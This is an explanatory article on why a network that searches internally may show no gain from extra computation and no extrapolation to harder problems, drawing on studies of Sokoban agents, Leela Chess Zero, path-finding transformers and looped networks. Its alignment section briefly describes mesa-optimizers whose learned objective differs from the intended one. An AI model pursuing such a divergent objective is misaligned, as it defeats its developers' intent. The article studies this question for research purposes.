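# Why a neural network that searches internally can show no gain from extra computation and no extrapolation to harder problems

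## Two behavioural tests for search inside a network, and how a search can fail them

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, using weights that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Programmers have long written search by hand. A chess engine, for example, lists possible moves, works out where they lead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Training can in principle produce something similar inside a network, called learned search, where activations hold the candidate moves and their scores without anyone having programmed the search.

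Reading a network's weights rarely reveals whether it searches, so researchers often use two behavioural tests. The first gives a trained network more computation on the same input and checks whether it does better, as a chess engine does with more time (the compute-gain signature). The second gives the network problems larger or harder than any in training and checks whether it still solves them (the extrapolation signature). Passing both tests is decent evidence of search, but failing both is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because a network can search and still show neither signature. Such false negatives can have causes as simple as an output layer of the wrong size.

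### Why the answer matters for alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the field's interest in learned search goes back to a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and explicitly represents that function. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches over weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on.

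Their toy example is a maze in which every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the red-seeking agent may reliably navigate to a red object instead of a door.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm; its human designer did the optimizing. Behavioural tests can therefore give only indirect evidence about mesa-optimization.

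The same paper contains an argument for expecting search to cope with new situations. Suppose an environment has N kinds of instance, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). Training has a total optimization power P, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search on whichever instance it meets, and spread the rest over all N instances as ready-made heuristics. Each instance then gets

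(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. One more bit of internal search adds 1 to this total and costs f′(x)/N, so search pays for itself as long as f′(x) is below N. The more diverse the environment, the more search training should favour.

Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable simplifications. They also note that x is limited by the computation available to the network at run time. This limit matters for the two tests because the argument gives reason to expect success only on new instances that x bits of search can handle.

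### Search, plans and look-ahead

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest definitions of a plan and of search. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract those actions from its internal state accurately enough, and if changing that state changes the actions in the way the simple model predicts. To count as search, the process must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

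A network can meet the definition of a plan without meeting the definition of search. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that this was true of their own Sokoban network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of network and described its algorithm as resembling a parallel search from both ends of the problem. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent does not have to hold rival plans side by side. Much of the apparent disagreement seems to be about terminology. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later analysis by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), found plans growing from both boxes and goals with a form of backtracking.

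Look-ahead is a still weaker property, which requires only that the network use information about future moves, possibly along a single line of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found it in the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. A policy network maps a state, here a chess position, to probabilities over actions. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Some of the networks that researchers have examined since do compare several lines and others do not, so evidence of look-ahead in one of them is not enough to show search in the strict sense.

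Being able to decode a model's future outputs from its activations is not enough to show even look-ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 with the next even number. Its future outputs could probably be decoded from its activations, although the task requires no planning.

The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that researchers who use the strict definition of search are looking for the wrong thing. It argues that a network that runs each layer once cannot reuse a subroutine, so it would have to learn a separate copy of a search procedure in layer after layer. Training is then more likely to find a messy stack of heuristics with search-like parts, similar to what a grandmaster uses with one second to move. If that is right, many networks will fall somewhere between search and no search, and they should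 respond only weakly to both tests.

### The two tests on Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) took the opposite starting point from Hubinger's group. They defined planning by behaviour because they did not want to exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three abilities in an agent: generalizing across a huge space of situations, learning from relatively little data, and making good use of extra thinking time.

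Guez and colleagues' agent, called DRC for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, is a recurrent network: it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries an internal state from each step to the next. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose state keeps the layout of the grid and which applies the same small filters at every square. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times per move, so it applies nine layers in sequence before each action. The readout, which turns the network's internal activations into an answer, flattens the grid of activations into a list and feeds it to a small fully connected network. Guez and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, all 10×10 with four boxes. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

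In the thinking-time test, trained networks' chosen actions were replaced with no-ops, actions that have no effect, for up to 10 steps at the start of an episode. During these thinking steps, the network kept receiving the same picture and updating its state. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, measured on five networks with 5,000 levels each. An LSTM with fully connected layers, which does not keep the grid layout, did not improve.

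The DRC's measured gain depended on the choice of levels. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. DRC(3,3) already solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, so it could not have gained five points there, and testing it only on those levels would have shown almost no benefit from extra computation. The LSTM's flat result is harder to interpret than the DRC's gain, because the LSTM may not search at all, or its search may finish or break down within its usual number of steps.

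There were two tests of generalization. In one, Guez and colleagues limited the number of training levels and tested on unseen levels from the same source. With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. This is good evidence against memorization, but the test levels were no harder than the training levels.

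In the other version, the extrapolation test proper, Guez and colleagues tested the networks trained on four boxes on levels with up to seven. At seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). They cite a loss of 34% for I2A, an earlier agent with forward simulation built into its architecture. The agent with explicit planning machinery therefore extrapolated worst, though I would not read too much into one comparison across papers.

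 Throughout, the grid stayed at 10×10, so these levels were larger only in their number of boxes.

A network can also pass either test without searching. Bush and colleagues point out that some mechanism other than planning could produce the same behaviour, and that only evidence from inside the network can show whether it plans.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple model, often little more than a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one on Leela to predict the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. On puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela reached only 15%, so the probe's own training does not fully explain its accuracy.

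A quantity can be readable from a network's activations and still play no part in the output, so interventions are needed to test whether the network uses it. For instance, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the Sokoban player's future movements fairly well, but editing the activations to indicate a different movement changed the action accordingly in only about 7% of cases.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations during one run with those saved from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Jenner and colleagues paired each chess puzzle with a copy that differed in one small detail, chosen to have a large effect on Leela's output and little effect on the weaker network's. Leela is a transformer,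 a network whose attention heads move information between positions in the input. Each of the 64 squares is a position, so they could patch one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

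Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a specific alternative. The replacement value can be zero, an average, noise, or activations from other inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours activations from other inputs because they occur naturally in the network. In Leela, Jenner and colleagues set to zero a single attention weight that carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. This cut the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

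The logit lens applies a network's final output head directly to its intermediate layers, skipping the layers in between. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts it to Leela to obtain a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

These tools work on ordinary inputs at the network's ordinary depth, so they can support a claim of look-ahead or search even when both behavioural tests are negative. They can also give false negatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan was, but acknowledged that the network might search with a heuristic they had not thought to look for.

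### What a search needs before either signature can appear

Imagine a recurrent network that solves mazes by spreading distances outward from the exit, one square per step, and then moves to whichever neighbouring square has the lowest number. It compares alternatives and picks the best. Suppose its training mazes were small and it always ran for 20 steps. For it to solve a much larger maze, or to benefit from more steps, several things have to go right:

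- The network must encode the larger input correctly. If it cannot tell which squares are neighbours in the bigger maze, it will run a sound search on the wrong maze.
- The step rule, the learned computation that carries the search from one state to the next, must hold on new states. Training never produced a distance above 20, and a rule that adds one correctly up to 20 may not do so at 60.
- Enough steps must be available. An exit 60 squares away needs 60 steps, and a network with a fixed stack of layers has no way to take them.
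- The state must stay stable. Once the distances are right, further steps have to leave them alone, and small errors must not build up over a long run.
- The readout must report the result. It has to accept an input of the new size, and it must not replace the answer with something else. Sandmann and colleagues found chess positions in which Leela's middle layers had the correct move and the final output did not.

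The compute-gain test keeps the input the same, so a network rarely fails it because of the encoding. But the test can show a gain only if the usual number of steps leaves some problems unsolved. If every exit in the test mazes lies within 20 squares, the imaginary network gains nothing from a 21st step, however well it searches.

One failure is enough to hide a signature, and one failure can hide another. If the maze network runs for 60 steps but its readout accepts only small mazes, it still fails to solve the larger maze, even though its internal distances may now be correct.

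## Search that can reach only as far as the layers allow

The imaginary maze network can at least run for more steps. A standard transformer cannot. It produces each output in a single forward pass, in which the input goes through every layer once, in order. Developers fix the number of layers before training, and each layer has its own weights. Running the last layer a second time would not continue a search, because training fitted that layer to the output of the layer before it. (Architectures that reuse one block of layers avoid this problem.)

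So the compute-gain test has nothing to vary inside a forward pass. A language model gets more computation when it writes out its reasoning as a chain of thought, because each new token requires another pass that takes the earlier tokens as input. But part of the search is then in the text, so an improvement is weak evidence about what a single pass can do. Filler tokens, which carry no content, allow a fairer test. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), recent language models can use them to do better at mathematics without a chain of thought. But filler tokens give the network more positions to compute in without adding layers, so a search whose steps must happen one after another may gain nothing from them.

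The fixed number of layers also limits how far an internal search can reach, which matters for the extrapolation test. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) gives a general argument that some limit exists. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot tell, for graphs of any size, whether all the vertices are connected. A known class of very shallow circuits can simulate such a transformer, so if the transformer could solve this problem, those circuits could solve it too, along with every problem solvable in a logarithmic amount of memory. Complexity theorists generally doubt that shallow circuits are that powerful. Where the limit lies for a particular network depends on what it does with each layer.

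### Doubling the reach at each layer

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths. Each input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, along with a start vertex and a goal vertex. The network must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The difficulty of an example is its look-ahead distance, the number of steps a search must cover to determine the next vertex. This is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a search can identify the right direction either by reaching the goal or by ruling out every wrong branch.

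The network's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. In ordinary random graphs, the look-ahead distance is usually one or two. A network trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a distance of five, even though its training data included some examples that hard. Saparov and colleagues designed a "balanced" distribution, in which every look-ahead distance is equally common and simple shortcuts do not reveal the answer. Their network has six layers with one attention head each and takes graphs of up to 41 vertices. The largest possible look-ahead distance in a graph that size is 20, which occurs when two branches of 20 vertices each extend from the start vertex. After training on 883 million balanced examples, the network was nearly perfect on new graphs at every distance.

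The algorithm found in the network is called path merging. The activations at each vertex's token hold a set of vertices reachable from that vertex, and each layer merges sets. For example, suppose a start vertex S has two branches, A→B→C→D→E and V→W→X→Y→Z, and the goal is E. The network has to choose between A and V.

| After layer | Set held at A | Set held at V | Steps covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
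| 1 | A, B | V, W | 1 |
| 2 | A, B, C | V, W, X | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | V, W, X, Y, Z | 4 |

In the first layer, each vertex adds its direct successor to its set. In the second, A's set ends at B, so attention copies in B's set, which is B and C. In the third, A's set ends at C, so attention copies in C's set, which by then contains C, D and E. This adds two vertices in one step. The same update happens at every vertex in parallel. After three layers, the goal is in A's set but not in V's, so the network can choose A. (The network can also do this in reverse, with each set holding the vertices that lead to a given vertex.) This fits the strict definition of search fairly well, because the network computes where both branches lead and selects the one that contains the goal.

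If every merge used the largest sets available, the reach would double with each layer, from 1 in the first to 32 in the sixth. Saparov and colleagues trained the same architecture on look-ahead distances up to 12 and then tested it on longer ones. The trained network solved 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Doubling would have taken it to 32, or to 16 if the last layer only delivered the answer. A network with the same number of layers, trained on distances up to 20, solved them all, so the number of layers was not the obstacle.

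Saparov and colleagues attribute the limit to merges that are not maximal. A merge is maximal when it combines the largest sets available at that layer, and a noticeable share of the network's merges did not. Training did not require maximal merges, because six layers are more than the task needs and the training distances do not line up with powers of two. For example, a hypothetical network whose reach grew from layer to layer as 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 14 would get every training example right and fail at 15. This explains why the limit was below 32 but not why it was 14, which the researchers did not derive from the merges they counted.

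The evidence for path merging comes from tracing individual examples. Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, to zero or to a large value, and identified those that affected the output. They then altered single vertices and positions in the input to see what information each of these attention operations relied on. They counted an example as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the correct path, an unbroken chain of merges led from its token in the first layer to the final output. They examined 2,000 new graphs, 100 for each look-ahead distance. Path merging explained almost all the examples for the trained networks, but the method did not find it in an untrained network. The trained networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics.

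Training on larger graphs does not reliably produce a longer search. Among eight-layer networks trained from 14 random initializations per graph size, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn 31-vertex graphs more easily either. A network from a failed run would do badly on large graphs because it never learned to search them, so a negative result on a test for internal search would be correct.

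### One tree level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a slower algorithm in another six-layer network. The network receives a binary tree of 16 nodes, written as a list of edges, and has to output the path from the root to a given leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

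The first layer joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to the final position, where the network produces its output. Each later layer uses the edge leading into the current node to find that node's parent. The network climbs from the goal towards the root one level at a time, so six layers take it up five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network never has to choose between paths. Backward chaining is therefore look-ahead along a single line and is not search in the strict sense.

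The researchers tested this account by replacing the output of one attention head with its output on a different tree, chosen so that both trees had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should make no difference. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the account still held for the first four layers but failed for the last two.

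The network has two ways of handling longer paths. One uses positions whose own content it does not need, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. There, the network climbs the tree from other nodes while it also climbs from the goal, and it then joins the resulting paths. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, together they give a path from A to G. Patching the register tokens with activations from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and hardly any at five, but a large effect beyond that. Filler tokens might help a language model in a similar way, by giving it more places to start from.

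The other is a guess, in which the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that are not leaves. This works well when the goal is far away, because a leaf cannot lead to a distant goal and a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches.

With these two additions, overall accuracy is 99.7%, so it can't drop much at six edges. The interventions reveal the limit on backward chaining, but a researcher with only the test scores would probably miss it. The internal analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

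### Graphs beyond a network's capacity

The maximum range of a simplified transformer can be calculated exactly. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such a network can tell if a path joins two vertices of an undirected graph. With L layers, the network can be correct on every graph of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two connected vertices.

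The proof uses the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and also along its diagonal. An entry of A^k is positive exactly when the two vertices are at most k steps apart. Leaving out scaling factors and setting the weights to the identity, an attention layer in this network computes

(h hᵀ) h

from its input h. If h contains A^r, the result contains A^r · A^r · A^r = A^(3r), so each layer triples the range. Put another way, a vertex can attend to any vertex whose neighbourhood of radius r overlaps its own, which may be 2r steps away, and copying that neighbourhood takes it another r steps. The input already contains A itself, so two layers reach 9 steps and three reach 27.

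Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of nonnegative weights can do better. With sufficiently many vertices, every such network with L layers gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong. The networks they trained had the predicted limits even when their weights could be negative. A two-layer network was at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that, and a three-layer network had the same drop after 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

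However, training does not always find this algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, even though the longest path in such a chain is 9 steps, which two layers can handle. The networks had mostly learned a degree heuristic, which predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. That is often true in random graphs, but it fails for two separate dense clusters.

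The heuristic comes from training graphs that are too large for the network. If two vertices are connected by a path of 15 steps, a two-layer network cannot establish this by matrix powers, so training can reduce the error on that pair only by giving more weight to the vertices' degrees. Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because the heuristic predicts connections in them that do not exist. The network ends up relying on the heuristic if enough of the training graphs are connected and beyond its capacity.

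Ye and colleagues tried leaving the graphs the network could not handle out of the training data. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9 then solved the two-chain graphs as well. In their simplified network, including a small proportion of oversized graphs did no harm, but leaving out too many graphs did. One-layer networks, which have a capacity of 3, failed to generalize beyond diameter 2 when trained only on graphs up to that diameter. This resembles the network of Saparov and colleagues that was trained up to 12 and got no further than 14.

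A network can therefore score near zero on harder graphs for quite different reasons. The network trained on small graphs has the right algorithm, but with a short reach, so the result is a false negative. The one trained on too many oversized graphs relies mainly on a shortcut, so the result is a true negative.

The most recent proof concerns a network that combines written search with internal look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, consider depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. The network writes each move as a token. Before each move, it checks internally whether any unvisited child of the current vertex lies within a certain range of the goal. They proved that a k-layer transformer, for k of at least 3, can do this with a look-ahead of

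1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. The first layer records the edges, the second collects direct neighbours, and the last chooses the move. Each of the k − 3 layers in between doubles the range.

For six layers the formula gives 9 steps, well short of the 20 that Saparov and colleagues observed on their own task with the same number of layers. The formula guarantees what some choice of weights can achieve, so it should not be used to predict where a trained network will fail. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the written search, but only for a two-layer network that has no doubling layers and whose first layer is fixed in advance.

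### Deep language models with a short reach

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found in *The Depth Ceiling* that large language models have a very short search range, although they have far more layers than these small networks and the formulas above might suggest an enormous range. The experiments used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central vertex and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network has to name the first vertex on the correct branch without writing any intermediate steps. Each training run used branches of a single length, so the network never saw easier versions of the problem.

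An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch handled branches of three steps but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reached five steps. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March 2026, but it reached seven steps with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because they count any performance reliably better than guessing as success.

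Even if each layer could follow only one edge and the first layer were used to read the edges, eight layers would cover seven steps. Adding more layers did not help either, so too few layers cannot be the explanation. The training signal is a more likely cause. A network gets the answer right only if every step works, so training does not reward it for learning part of the algorithm. The balanced data of Saparov and colleagues include short problems, which can teach a network the steps it needs for longer ones. Writing out the steps also removes the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

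Models that had learned the five-step problem did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. So a model may be able to carry out a procedure on longer problems than the ones it can learn the procedure from.

Beyond their limit, several models scored below random guessing. They often named a later vertex on the correct branch instead of its first vertex, as a procedure would if it worked backwards from the goal and ran out of steps. Errors of this kind made up 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, but models that had never learned the task did not show this pattern. Judged by accuracy alone, a model with an unfinished procedure would therefore rank below one that guesses.

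I take this as evidence of look-ahead more than of search, because attention in the small transformer concentrated on the path from the goal back to the centre, which is a single line. These limits are not permanent in language models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes a trend towards more factual reasoning steps within a single pass.

### Telling a capped search from a memorized answer

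A sudden drop in accuracy at the maximum distance the layers allow is good evidence for a capped search. The drop Ye and colleagues found is especially convincing because it moved from 9 to 27 when the network had a third layer. If the network were only looking up memorized answers, there would be no reason to expect a drop at either distance.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) covers a contrasting case, in which a network can answer without searching. Roy and Saparov trained four-layer transformers on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, with a label for whether a path leads from the first to the second. The edges are never in the input, so the network has to store what it learns about the graph in its weights. In a grid graph, each vertex has coordinates, and a path exists exactly when none of the goal's coordinates is smaller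 than the start's. A network that has learned the coordinates can answer with one comparison, whether the vertices are 2 steps apart or 20. Transformers learned low-dimensional grids well but struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such convenient coordinates. Success on distant pairs in a grid is therefore not evidence of search, and the number of layers gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall with distance.

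Predicting where accuracy should drop requires knowing the step rule as well as the number of layers. Six layers reach 5 edges with backward chaining, 32 with doubling and 729 with tripling. Even the right rule gives only an upper limit if training did not push the network to use its layers fully. The drop after 14 in the network of Saparov and colleagues is close to the end of the training range, where one would also expect a network to fail if it had learned only the kinds of problem it saw. Their tracing of the merges supports the other explanation, that the network does search but its layers limit how far it can reach.

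That tracing should use problems below the drop, where the algorithm still works from start to finish. It takes a lot of compute, because the number of forward passes grows with the square of the input length, and Saparov and colleagues applied it only to small networks. Checking whether the wrong answers lie on the right branch is much easier for a large language model.

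## Recurrent networks that work only near the number of steps they were trained on

A recurrent network reuses the same layers, so a tester can run it for more steps than it ran in training. If each pass through those layers carries out one step of a search, more passes should take the search further. The Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues gained from a few extra steps. Many other recurrent networks gain nothing, or replace a right answer with a wrong one, because training checked their output only after certain numbers of steps.

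### Extra steps that help, then hurt

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and ran them for longer on harder ones. Their recurrent block has four layers. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks with the same number of layers, each with its own weights.

One task was prefix sums, where the input is a string of bits and each output bit shows whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, a 48-layer recurrent network solved 35% of 40-bit strings, and a 48-layer feed-forward network solved 23%. With more iterations, recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings.

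In the second task, networks trained on 9×9 mazes had to mark the exact shortest path in 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations, and over 70% when run for 25. The third task was chess puzzles. The networks trained on 600,000 easy puzzles and were tested on 100,000 harder ones, and extra iterations helped there too.

Prefix sums need iteration but no search, because there are no choices to make. The network's intermediate outputs settled in order from the first bit to the last, much as they would in a simple loop over the string. Mazes have dead ends and chess positions have competing moves, so search would be useful in both. The scores alone don't show whether the networks searched.

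Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident. This rule is sensible, but it can hide the damage done by running the network too long, because a good answer at iteration 25 still counts even if the output deteriorates by iteration 100.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) showed in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that such damage is common. They used the term "overthinking" for cases where a network's output gets worse when it runs for many more iterations than in training. They suspected two causes. First, the network received the problem only at the start, so its record of the maze could degrade as the block repeatedly processed it. Second, training always used the same number of iterations, so the network could learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as something it does only on the fifth.

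Their first remedy, recall, feeds the original problem x into the block at every iteration alongside the current state φ:

φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x])

The second is a progressive loss. If m is the maximum number of training iterations, each training step picks a random n between 0 and m − 1 and runs the network for n iterations without computing gradients. It then treats the result as a fresh starting state, runs another k iterations, with k random between 1 and m − n, and penalizes the errors in the output. The full loss is

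L = (1 − α) · L(m iterations) + α · L(progressive)

For prefix sums, m was 30 and α was 1, so the training loss included only the progressive term. Because the starting point is random, the network can't rely on the iteration number, and training favours a step that improves whatever partial solution it receives.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved mazes of 59×59 and 201×201. Earlier systems of this kind had solved strings of up to 48 bits and mazes of up to 13×13. Once the new networks reached an answer, their output stayed the same for thousands of iterations.

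The training mazes were still 9×9, so whether the extrapolation signature appears can depend on how the network receives its input and on the training loss. The older networks may have learned the same maze-solving procedure but failed to sustain it, or the progressive loss may have taught a different one. Either way, failure at 59×59 was poor evidence about what a recurrent network can learn from small mazes.

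Later work has continued to change the training. *DART* (2026) leaves the recurrent architecture unchanged and attributes the main difficulty to invalid solutions vastly outnumbering valid ones. It also points out that a problem can be harder without being larger if its statement gives less information.

### A finite window of useful steps

For one simple network, we can calculate when extra steps help and when they start to do harm. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a looped transformer, which applies one transformer block repeatedly. Its task is to decide whether each pair of vertices is connected, the same task Ye and colleagues used.

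The input is a matrix P that describes one step of a random walk on the graph. On a graph made of paths, the walker moves to each neighbouring vertex with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays put. The matrix power Pᵐ gives the probabilities after m steps. The walker never leaves the component where it started, and after enough steps it is equally likely to be at any vertex in that component. The network trains to output this final distribution.

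As in the network of Ye and colleagues, each pass through the block cubes the current matrix, so t loops compute 3ᵗ steps of the walk. The readout then divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two vertices' diagonal entries, and labels the pair as connected if the result exceeds 0.5. A positive entry can still fall below this threshold, so the readout labels a connected pair correctly only after the walk has spread fairly evenly. This takes far more steps than there are edges separating the two vertices.

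Training leaves a small bias in this procedure. Yang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about the starting weights and the training data, all the network's weights come down to one number γ. After t loops, the network's state is

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where E is a matrix with 1/N in every entry and N is the number of vertices. E treats all vertices as equally connected, so it contains no information about the graph. If γ is exactly 1, the network computes the pure random walk. If γ is slightly below 1, the state moves towards E. The exponent of γ grows as 1, 4, 13, 40, because each loop cubes the shrinkage so far and adds one more factor.

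Training pushes γ below 1 because the walk is not quite even after the K loops used in training. Shrinking the state slightly towards E reduces the remaining squared error. The optimum is

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1))

where δ is the average squared error of the pure walk after K loops, and κ is the average number of components minus one.

Suppose the network trains with K = 3 on graphs made of eight separate paths with four vertices each, so that N = 32. Then δ/κ is about 0.00022 and γ is about 0.999983. After three loops, the graph-dependent part of the state has shrunk by only 0.02%, so the bias is practically invisible in training. The test graph has the same 32 vertices, arranged as two paths of 16. The formulas give these scores:

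| Loops | Steps of the walk | Graph-dependent part left | Score for the two ends of a path | Score for vertices on different paths | All labels correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 | 99.98% | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| 4 | 81 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.00 | No |
| 5 | 243 | 99.8% | 0.68 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 729 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 10 | 59,049 | 61% | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 11 | 177,147 | 22% | 1.00 | 0.64 | No |
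| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

Yang and colleagues also proved a general guarantee. The network labels every pair correctly if the number of test loops T satisfies

log₃( ln[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−ln ρ) ) < T < log₃( 1 + (3ᴷ − 1)/ln(1 + δ/κ) · ln[1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)] )

Here τ is the threshold, s is the size of the largest component in the test graph, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of P below 1, which is close to 1 when the walk spreads slowly. In the example, the limits are 5.46 and 10.71, so the guarantee covers 6 to 10 loops. Five loops also work, so the guarantee is slightly conservative. Yang and colleagues report that their own run of this example gave perfect labels at 6 loops, missed connections with too few loops, and false connections with too many.

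A tester who tries only 4 loops finds that the network still gets the larger graph wrong, as it did at 3. All its errors are missed connections between distant vertices, which we would also expect from a network that had memorized short connections. The network seems to show neither a gain from extra computation nor extrapolation to harder problems, although a fifth loop would have produced a perfect answer.

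At 20 loops, the network labels every pair as connected, whatever the graph, and half of the labels are wrong. It does the same on the small graphs from training, which it had solved at 3 loops, so extra computation appears to destroy an ability. The table shows that the network has a general procedure that works from 5 to 10 loops, but a tester who tried only 20 could easily conclude that it never had one.

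The number of training loops strongly affects how far the network extrapolates. In an experiment with 8,192 vertices, Yang and colleagues trained networks on paths of 13 vertices. At the best single test depth, a network trained with 3 loops solved paths of up to 18 vertices. With 4 training loops the limit was 56, with 5 it was 1,000, and with 6 the network solved paths of every length tested, up to 4,096 vertices.

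Harder training problems can also make extrapolation worse if the number of loops stays the same. With 5 training loops, the limit fell from 1,000 vertices to 96 when the training paths grew from 13 to 21 vertices. With training paths of 56 vertices, the limit was 31, so the network could not solve paths as long as those it had trained on. Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose the best depth, which biases these limits upward.

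The theory covers a simplified transformer with linear attention and no feed-forward layers, and its guarantee assumes that training reaches the optimum, which gets harder with more loops. From one starting point, networks trained with up to 4 loops reached the optimum, but those trained with 6 or 8 barely improved. On random graphs, the measured windows were wider than the guaranteed ones, and accuracy rose and fell in the same way.

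This network spreads information about connections in every direction at once and never selects one path over another, so it does not search in the strict sense. But a search built on the same kind of repeated step would have the same two limits, because information would need time to spread and small errors would grow with each repetition.

### Correct answers at steps the stopping rule skips

Whether a network appears to extrapolate also depends on the step at which the tester reads its answer. To measure how much this matters, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy at the step where the network would normally stop with oracle-over-iterations accuracy. The oracle score counts an input of length n as solved if the network's output is correct after any loop from 1 to n + 2.

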